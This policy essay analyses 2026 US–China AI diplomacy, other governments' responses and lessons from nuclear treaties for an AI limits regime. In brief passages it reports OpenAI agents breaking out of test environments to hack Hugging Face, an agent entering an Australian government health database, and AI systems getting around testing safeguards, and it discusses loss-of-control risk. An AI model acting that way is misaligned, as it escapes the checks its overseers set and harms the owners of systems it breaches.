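Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in May, September and November 2026, but they have announced no limit on what anyone may build. They agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, and the American side says both leaders want humans involved in military decisions. This requires nothing of other states, so it is not yet a regime, and other governments have had no US–China terms to accept or refuse. Most governments that have spoken publicly want more rules for advanced AI and a role in writing them.

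### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together for the good of the international community. The United States at first issued no similar statement, and China gave no timetable, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

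The White House confirmed the dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two governments will hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than any human. The governments will also open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some have compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

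Third states have reason to care which incidents the channel covers. On the day Xi's visit began, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had got into a government database of health statistics. If the channel covers such cases, Washington and Beijing could discuss an incident in Australia before Canberra knew about it. Michel Jobert objected to the US–Soviet agreement of 1973 on similar grounds. A channel that each side used only to warn the other about its own systems would be much harder to object to.

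Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI, but his descriptions of the agreement varied. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing its target, but the other two might not.

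The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments announced that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. More than a week after Shenzhen, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

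The two governments publicly disagree about whether the world needs AI rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the APEC leaders he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards. The two countries are also still competing. *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Washington summit did not ease American export controls on technology. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

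### Two proposals for limits

Neither government has proposed a joint regime, but a private group has drafted one for them. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that thinks superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training any model using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The coalition would also stop research that brings superhuman AI closer and track AI chips so that members could check on one another. People could keep using existing AI applications.

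The cap would also bind the two leaders, so the draft does not divide states into two legal classes as the NPT does. Other countries would still give up a lot. A company such as Mistral AI in Paris could no longer train a competitive new model, and its customers would have to rely on existing models, the best of which are mostly American or Chinese. The agreement would also have to restrain states that did not sign, because one country training far above the cap could build the system the others had agreed not to build. The coalition would need some way to keep chips from that country or make it stop.

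In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a much looser arrangement, calling on developers to slow down. The economist García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, writes that he combined this with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). The stated aim was to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the slowdown, as did Elon Musk, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it.

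García Herrero accepts that the safety concerns are real but thinks the commercial motive is obvious. In this view, slowing down alone would put American companies at a disadvantage, while a slowdown that included China would preserve their lead. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering, and the Global Times, a Chinese party newspaper, called it a Cold War playbook. Although China is one of the two powers in the institute's draft, it saw Amodei's plan much as it had seen the 1963 test ban, as a way for others to protect a lead.

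### The September call

On 21 September, two days before Xi's visit to Washington began, a group of governments led by Norway and Finland issued a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and signatories. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states signed at the launch, along with European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. By the next day, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counted 21 countries. The United States and China were not among them.

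The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A prominent example came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI described the episode in detail as the General Assembly opened.

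The appeal calls on companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get expert help. United Nations members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

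The appeal is weaker than some press coverage suggested. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a call for binding government oversight, but its signatories committed only to exploring the idea of an international institution. They did ask for mandatory testing, and they wanted all this done "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, which was probably important to signatories such as Kenya and South Africa.

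Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the General Assembly on 26 September. He wanted states to consider a United Nations framework convention, a broad treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves the details for later, as the climate convention does. He also thought AI might need an international body like the IAEA or the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for telecommunications. But he said it was too late for a halt, given "the superpower rivalry" and the money at stake for companies that already had frontier models.

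Singapore's Balakrishnan argued that every state needed a meaningful stake in the rules, including those without leading AI models, great wealth or large arsenals. Zhou Enlai gave much the same reason in 1964 for inviting every state to talks on nuclear weapons. Singapore's proposal is easier to act on than Zhou's because a framework convention can begin with very modest duties. Garekar reports that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework in his own speech.

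### France, the Security Council and the Paris declaration

France did not sign the September appeal at its launch, but as president of the Security Council that month it called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI for 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

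At that meeting Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, said that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. The Security Council is a small body in which five states hold vetoes, but France had at least brought the discussion to a forum where other states could speak. In 1962, by contrast, France left its seat at the Geneva disarmament committee empty.

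President Emmanuel Macron then hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them joining by video. In the resulting declaration, reproduced in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories state that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI. The text does not criticise a two-power arrangement, though a reader could take that statement as a mild answer to one.

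*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI.

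Governments and developers committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to install ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. Both groups promised to share information about serious incidents and will consider whether a new mechanism would help them do so.

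Much of this wording leaves loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing practices. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

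Still, Macron obtained signatures from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, while the US government stayed out. In the 1960s no French president could have asked the makers of American bombs for any promise. The promise is voluntary, and both companies remain under American law, but states outside the US–China talks can evidently deal with some of the developers directly.

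The table shows which of the larger states have put their names to the two texts.

| State | September call, at launch | Paris declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Yes | No |
| Spain | Yes | No |
| Turkey | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| India | No | No |
| United States | No | No |
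| China | No | No |

At least 24 states have signed one text or the other, but only five have signed both: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The split probably doesn't reflect a serious disagreement, since the Paris signatories say their declaration builds partly on the September call. It also builds on the Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023 as G7 chair and which produced voluntary guidelines for developers. Japan's preference for common standards therefore predates the Trump–Xi talks.

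### India and the demand for access

India's absence from both lists may not be a refusal. The September call remained open to other leaders, and India has stated its position elsewhere. At the Paris AI summit he co-chaired with Macron in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant giving everyone access to it, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skills and data are scarcest. India, France and China endorsed the summit's statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

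India has also been paying for some AI capacity of its own. In 2024 the government approved a national programme that includes subsidised computing power for researchers and start-ups. In the 1960s India mainly sought equal obligations and protection against a nuclear-armed China, whereas on AI Modi has mostly asked for a share of the technology.

China has been courting countries that want the same thing. On 29 July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that, according to García Herrero, is centred on open-source models and the Global South. She considers this both a business and a diplomatic opportunity for China, particularly if American companies slow down. China is therefore negotiating privately with Washington while offering everyone else a forum that it leads. Governments that join the new organisation gain a say in it, but they remain outside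 the talks between Trump and Xi.

### "Not part of the conversation"

García Herrero wrote in a Brussels Times opinion article, published on the last day of the Washington summit, that neither Washington nor Beijing intended to slow down and that the rest of the world, Europe included, was "not part of the conversation". She puts Europe in the "N-2" group, her term for everyone except the two leaders. Europe has a large economy but lags far behind them in frontier models and computing power.

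Europe's position is awkward because it already has the rules that others are now asking for. The European Union's AI Act provides for model evaluations, incident reports and capability thresholds, which Amodei also wants. Von der Leyen endorsed slowing the pace of AI on 16 September, and eight EU member states backed the September call. García Herrero thinks none of this affected Trump and Xi. She expects a "G2" that manages its own incidents, an American club for allies and a Chinese club for the Global South, with Brussels left "regulating products it does not make".

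She attributes the leaders' attitude to their interests. China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, where about two-thirds of people oppose building data centres and local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. A slowdown would limit China just as its advantages begin to show. Trump does not want one either, and posted that he wanted AI "exactly where it is". On her account, the two presidents agree that the race should continue.

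García Herrero's account of European weakness is persuasive about the summit but less so about the companies, and events since September count somewhat against it. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed the Paris declaration, and Washington sent a cabinet member to the meeting. The AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, which gives the EU some influence over products made elsewhere. García Herrero doubts this is worth much. She compares rules without leverage to a customs regime for other people's technology, and points out that customs officers are not good at stopping digital goods.

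### Building or borrowing

A country that distrusts rules made by others can try to build its own AI, as France built its own bomb. Macron has long argued for European AI capacity. In February 2025 he announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI, though much of the money was to come from the United Arab Emirates and a Canadian investment firm. On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to deepen their cooperation on computing power, defence and AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both had signed the Paris declaration three days earlier, so they evidently see no conflict between common rules and greater capacity.

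Independence is hard to achieve while the most advanced chips are under American export controls. For most countries, it is easier to use somebody else's model. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so a ministry or company can run one on its own machines without asking the developer's permission. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Chinese models are often cheap. García Herrero compares DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at 14 cents per million input tokens (small pieces of text), with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at five dollars. The two are not equally capable, but the cheaper one is good enough for many uses.

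She also reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, fell from about 70% in the autumn of 2025 to about 30% a year later. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of governments or large companies, and American laboratories still dominate the expensive end of the market. But the figures suggest that many users already depend on models that a US–China agreement might restrict.

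Open-weight models are an obvious target for such an agreement, because anyone who has the files can remove the safeguards. The Paris signatories recognised this danger but wanted to preserve the benefits of open development for research, innovation and safety. Several signatory companies, including Mistral and Hugging Face, depend on openness for part of their business. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop the release of powerful open-weight models, they would be taking away something other countries already use, which would give those countries a more concrete grievance than being left out of a meeting.

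### The vocabulary of the 1960s

García Herrero's "G2" comes close to the old charge of condominium, though she speaks for no government. She describes two rivals who manage a few dangers between them and leave everyone else out, but she does not accuse them of conspiring to hold Europe down.

The governments that signed the September call and the Paris declaration did not use the word "condominium" or accuse anyone of a monopoly in them. Balakrishnan complained about rules that serve only the strong, but he presented this as a reason to write better ones. He mentioned "unequal treaties", the expression that the People's Daily used against the NPT in 1968, but he was explaining China's determination to succeed in AI. He said China had missed the industrial revolution and suffered a century of humiliation, and did not intend to miss out again.

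Chinese Premier Li Qiang has come closest among senior officials to warning of a monopoly. When he proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, he said AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He was clearly criticizing the United States, which was restricting China's supply of chips. Ten months later, his government was calling China one of the two leading AI powers.

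Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, used the Indian phrase "nuclear apartheid" in the title of a 1998 article that defended India's nuclear tests that year and attacked a system that let five states keep the bomb. Modi's remarks on AI were about access, and it would be wrong to read the same accusation into them. When Singh wrote, the NPT had been denying India a recognised place among the nuclear powers for 30 years, but no AI agreement yet denies India anything.

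## What the nuclear precedent does and does not predict for AI

If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits for AI, the record from 1963 to 1996 suggests five predictions about how other states would respond:

1. Excluded states will attack limits that spare what the leaders already have.
2. Some of them will propose a more sweeping alternative.
3. States close to the capability will hold out, and states far from it will bargain.
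4. The hold-outs will join once they have the capability or a recognised place.
5. The agreement can survive a few hold-outs.

The evidence for these predictions is limited, coming mainly from two countries and two treaties. The most detailed text to test them on is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

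### What the leaders would keep

France and China attacked the test ban because it did not restrict existing bombs or underground tests. The MIRI draft is open to a similar objection, because its cap on new training would leave the existing American and Chinese models in use. French officials complained in 1963 that the treaty would freeze the leaders' arsenals, and their successors could make the same complaint about the leaders' AI models.

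The draft also gives the two leaders more control than the NPT did. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto its technical staff's decisions. The council could approve amendments by agreement, and it would not have to adopt other parties' suggestions. Any company planning a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Mistral could not train even a mid-sized model in France unless the American and Chinese governments both agreed. The NPT left inspection to an international agency and exempted France from it.

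But the leaders would give up more than the superpowers did in 1963. Scher and colleagues set the cap at about a quarter of the computation used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Washington and Beijing would have to stop their own largest training runs, whereas the test ban let the superpowers keep testing underground.

AI models are also much easier to copy than warheads. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a closed model first matched the score of the best downloadable one. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January at four months. If all training stopped, an outsider with enough chips could keep running a model three or four months behind the best public one. The laboratories' unreleased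 models may be further ahead, but this lead is still much smaller than the superpowers' lead in 1963.

Still, the prediction that excluded states will attack such limits is the safest of the five. Even China, which the MIRI draft makes a co-leader, accused Dario Amodei of trying to protect an American lead. Critics can also point to American strategy. American policymakers want to extend their lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), a column in a Pakistani newspaper.

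### More sweeping alternatives

So far, excluded governments have proposed milder alternatives than Zhou Enlai did. Singapore's framework convention and the September call would include more states than a two-power deal, but neither would require anyone to destroy a model or stop training.

Zhou could propose scrapping every nuclear weapon in 1963 because no Chinese hospital or factory depended on them. Abolishing frontier AI would be harder to propose because it would take away tools that companies and ministries around the world already pay for.

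The more ambitious counter-offers concern access to AI. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed on as founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. These offers resemble the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear energy more than Zhou Enlai's plan to abolish nuclear weapons.

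A government might still make a sweeping proposal if it came to believe that advanced AI could kill its citizens whoever built it. It would then have the reason Zhou gave in 1964 for including every state, and if it had no frontier developer of its own, it would give up less under strict limits than the United States and China would. In 1963 the sweeping plan came from an outsider, but for now the strictest detailed plan for AI would put the United States and China in charge.

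### Who could afford to hold out

France had the bomb before either treaty existed, and China was fourteen months from its first test when the test ban was signed in Moscow. Few of the states that a US–China regime would exclude are that close to frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual unit of frontier computing this year, at three to five billion dollars.

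A rich country could pay that once, but it would have to keep paying. A French bomb built in 1960 still worked as a weapon ten years later, whereas AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. The cost of a final training run for a frontier model has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continued, a run costing 300 million dollars this year would cost over a billion next year and nearly 13 billion in 2029.

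Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can on its own match American or Chinese AI, though several together could keep some freedom of choice. Forethought would rather middle powers build the factories, robots and semiconductors that powerful AI will need than try to build frontier models. Chatham House suggests smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

Developers can also train a model on chips in several distant places at once, which might allow more states to develop advanced AI. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the largest companies can adopt the same methods and will probably stay ahead.

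Most excluded states would therefore probably bargain, and some have more leverage than Mexico or Italy had in 1967. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls middle powers that can broker between Washington and Beijing "technological swing states." Some of the strongest are in the chip supply chain. MIRI notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips, and that two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for their memory. No non-nuclear state could have stopped the superpowers from making bombs in 1968, but the Netherlands could seriously disrupt the supply of AI chips, so an agreement that tracks chips would need its help.

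Taiwan would be harder to include. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Beijing, which called Taipei's signature on the NPT null and void, would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for the factories that matter most.

In AI, how close a state is to the capability is a poor guide to whether it would refuse to join a regime. It was an imperfect guide in the nuclear case too. India was closer to a bomb than most of the states that bargained, but it negotiated for years before refusing.

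### Joining late

France and China already had nuclear arsenals when they joined the NPT, and they joined as nuclear-weapon states, a status the treaty had left open to them since 1968. France then conducted a final series of nuclear tests.

Signing the NPT became easier for France as its weapons programme matured. AI development has no comparable end point, because a developer that stops training falls behind within months. A state that stayed out of an AI agreement until it had the models it wanted might therefore never join.

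A cut-off date for AI would also become outdated quickly, whereas the NPT's cut-off of 1 January 1967 has stayed useful for almost sixty years. If a treaty had set its threshold at the level of the best public model on 1 September 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have reached it, by Raschka's measure. Its developer published the model's files on 4 November, 64 days after that date, and any state with the right hardware could then have crossed the threshold by downloading them.

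A cap on computation has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs four times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in about 15 months. Their draft therefore also bans some AI research. It lets the head of the technical staff change the cap immediately for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. This would keep the cap up to date, but it would also let the United States and China keep changing what everyone else may do.

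Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people often overstate the problem of speed. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that remain in flux for years, not months. That is a good argument for rules on military use, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is less reassuring about a cap on training, because a better training method matters as soon as a developer adopts it.

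### The joining rule for a mid-sized AI power

France and China in 1992 fitted the rule that a state joins when *S* + *P* > *C*, where *S* is the value of recognised status, *P* is the penalty for staying out and *C* is the burden of the constraints. The table below applies this rule to a hypothetical country with one respectable AI company, no frontier model and mostly imported chips. The first row describes a two-power agreement that gives the country no seat and caps training below what its company can do. Each later row changes one term. The numbers are again illustrative.

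| Situation | *S* | *P* | *S* + *P* | *C* | Joins? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No seat, low cap, outsiders can still buy some chips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | No |
| The country gets a seat on the governing council | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Outsiders can no longer buy chips | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| The cap rises above what its company can train | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Outsiders can keep downloading new models | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | No |
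| Its company comes close to the frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | No |

With these numbers, a council seat, a chip embargo or a higher cap would each be enough to get the country to join, but its membership might last longer in some cases than in others. If it joined only to keep buying chips, it would have a reason to leave as soon as another supplier appeared, whereas if it joined for the seat, it would lose the seat by leaving.

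Raising the cap is attractive because it would reverse the NPT's inequality. A cap set above what mid-sized powers can train, but below what the leaders can, would mostly bind the leaders. But a higher cap would also allow more powerful models everywhere, including any that turned out to be dangerous.

Downloadable models make the outcome harder to predict. While developers keep releasing good ones, a country loses little by staying outside the agreement. If the agreement ended these releases, outsiders could keep using the models they had already downloaded, so the penalty for staying out would depend on whether members gained access to better ones.

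### When one hold-out might be enough

The NPT has survived the absence of India, Pakistan and Israel, as well as North Korea's withdrawal. The test ban survived 69 French and Chinese explosions in the atmosphere. Each added some fallout but did not undo the benefit of the superpowers moving their own tests underground. An AI agreement that dealt with cyberattacks or kept humans in charge of weapons could probably also survive a few hold-outs.

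Loss of control is different, because a single system that escaped human control could endanger everyone. MIRI, which thinks such a system could cause human extinction, argues that one careless project outside the agreement could make every member's sacrifices useless. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

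A hold-out's progress could also push members to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an outsider that buys enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. Developers have built one in as little as four months, so he recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or disable them. Finke's shorter notice would make the agreement easier to accept, but a few months of suspicion could end it.

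Members of an AI agreement might not know what a country outside it was doing. France and China announced their atmospheric tests, and other countries could detect the fallout anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that AI chips are harder to catch at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. A training run can also be split across several sites, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A large cluster would still be hard to hide completely, because 100,000 chips need roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. But a foreign government that found the building could not easily tell whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

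A country that stayed out of the regime could also publish the models it trained. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that releasing a trained model's files has no direct nuclear parallel. The most immediate problem is with a member, China, because its companies make the best downloadable models. China would have to stop some of its most successful developers from releasing their work before it could credibly ask anyone else to do so.

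MIRI nevertheless thinks a partial agreement could work, because the agreement's members would control the supply of advanced chips and outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. This is convincing as long as dangerous AI requires thousands of specialised chips. MIRI warns that better methods could eventually let outsiders build such AI with fewer, though it thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years.

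If denying chips failed, the MIRI draft would authorise "protective actions" as a last resort, from cyber operations to military attacks on AI hardware. These could target states that had never signed, and members would agree not to treat them as aggression. In 1963 Kennedy tried to interest Khrushchev in joint action against the Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev would not discuss it. The draft would write that kind of cooperation into a treaty. France and China remained legally free to test, whereas a state that stayed out of this agreement could be attacked for training a model. The charge that two powers were ruling the world together, which was false of most world politics in the 1960s, would be much harder to dismiss.

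### What the drafters could offer

France and China could still join the NPT later. An AI agreement could likewise let countries that join late earn a seat on its council. The proposal by Scher and colleagues allows this, but both founding countries would have to approve each new member.

If countries earned seats through AI capability, the agreement would reward them for racing to qualify. The NPT avoided this by setting a cutoff date that had already passed, but a past date would shut out latecomers. Drafters could instead award seats to countries that put their chips under inspection or control an essential part of the supply chain. Countries would then gain influence by making the agreement work. The leading countries might object that every new veto slows decisions. They could offer seats without vetoes, but those would be worth less to the countries that got them.

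Binding limits on the leaders would answer the French and Chinese complaint most directly, and there are precedents. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which made the United States and others scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required cuts of more than 4,000 warheads on each side. Mahmood objects that strategic arms control has worked only between equals, or when the weaker side decided it could not win. He finds no case in which a leader gave up its overall advantage. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, were similarly doubtful before the September summit, and one of them expected a hotline or working group at best.

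A leader might still accept limits if it thought the race was likely enough to end in catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyses the choice as a game in which an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing. A leader with an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance that the race ends in catastrophe can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96 from racing, slightly less than the 1 it would get from an agreement. If the chance of catastrophe is only 10%, racing is worth 1.08 and the leader does better by staying out.

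Much therefore depends on how dangerous the leader thinks AI is. The paper adds that the weaker side could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive to the leader. Such concessions might persuade Washington to join, but they would make the agreement less equal and give excluded states more to complain about.

Letting other states help draft the NPT worked fairly well in 1967 and 1968, when it produced the treaty's disarmament article and regular review conferences. The MIRI draft includes a review conference every three years but leaves amendments to the council. A conference that cannot make amendments may not satisfy anyone for long, given that the NPT's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document.

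Other states would probably care a good deal about when the limits end. Finke proposes a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. Italy wanted a fixed term for the NPT for similar reasons. Finke worries that under a simple expiry date, companies would spend the waiting period preparing to race again.

Consulting more states on the draft of an AI agreement need not take years, although the usual objection is that AI moves too fast for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build. But less than ten months passed between the identical American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 and the General Assembly's vote on the final text, and the other states won most of their gains in those months. Inspection might take years, since Euratom and the IAEA had to work out the details after the treaty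 was finished.

Access to benefits would matter most to countries that cannot build frontier models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses a possible model in the NPT's bargain, which gives states access to the technology if they accept inspection. MIRI proposes giving members time on the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies pool money to build computing infrastructure, because a frontier cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the training run done on it.

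Ahmad objects that a country that shares its technology can later take it away. Pakistan learned this from decades of American sanctions over its nuclear programme. He adds that in 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreigners from using two frontier AI systems that some universities and companies abroad already relied on. It restored access at the end of June. A promise of access would be worth little to a government that expected Washington to withdraw that access in the next dispute.

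If each member had its own copy of the model, the leaders could not cut off its access, but nobody could take the model back if the member misused it or let someone steal it. A compromise would be to place shared clusters in several member countries, so that no single government could switch off all of them. Members would still depend on the leaders for new chips.
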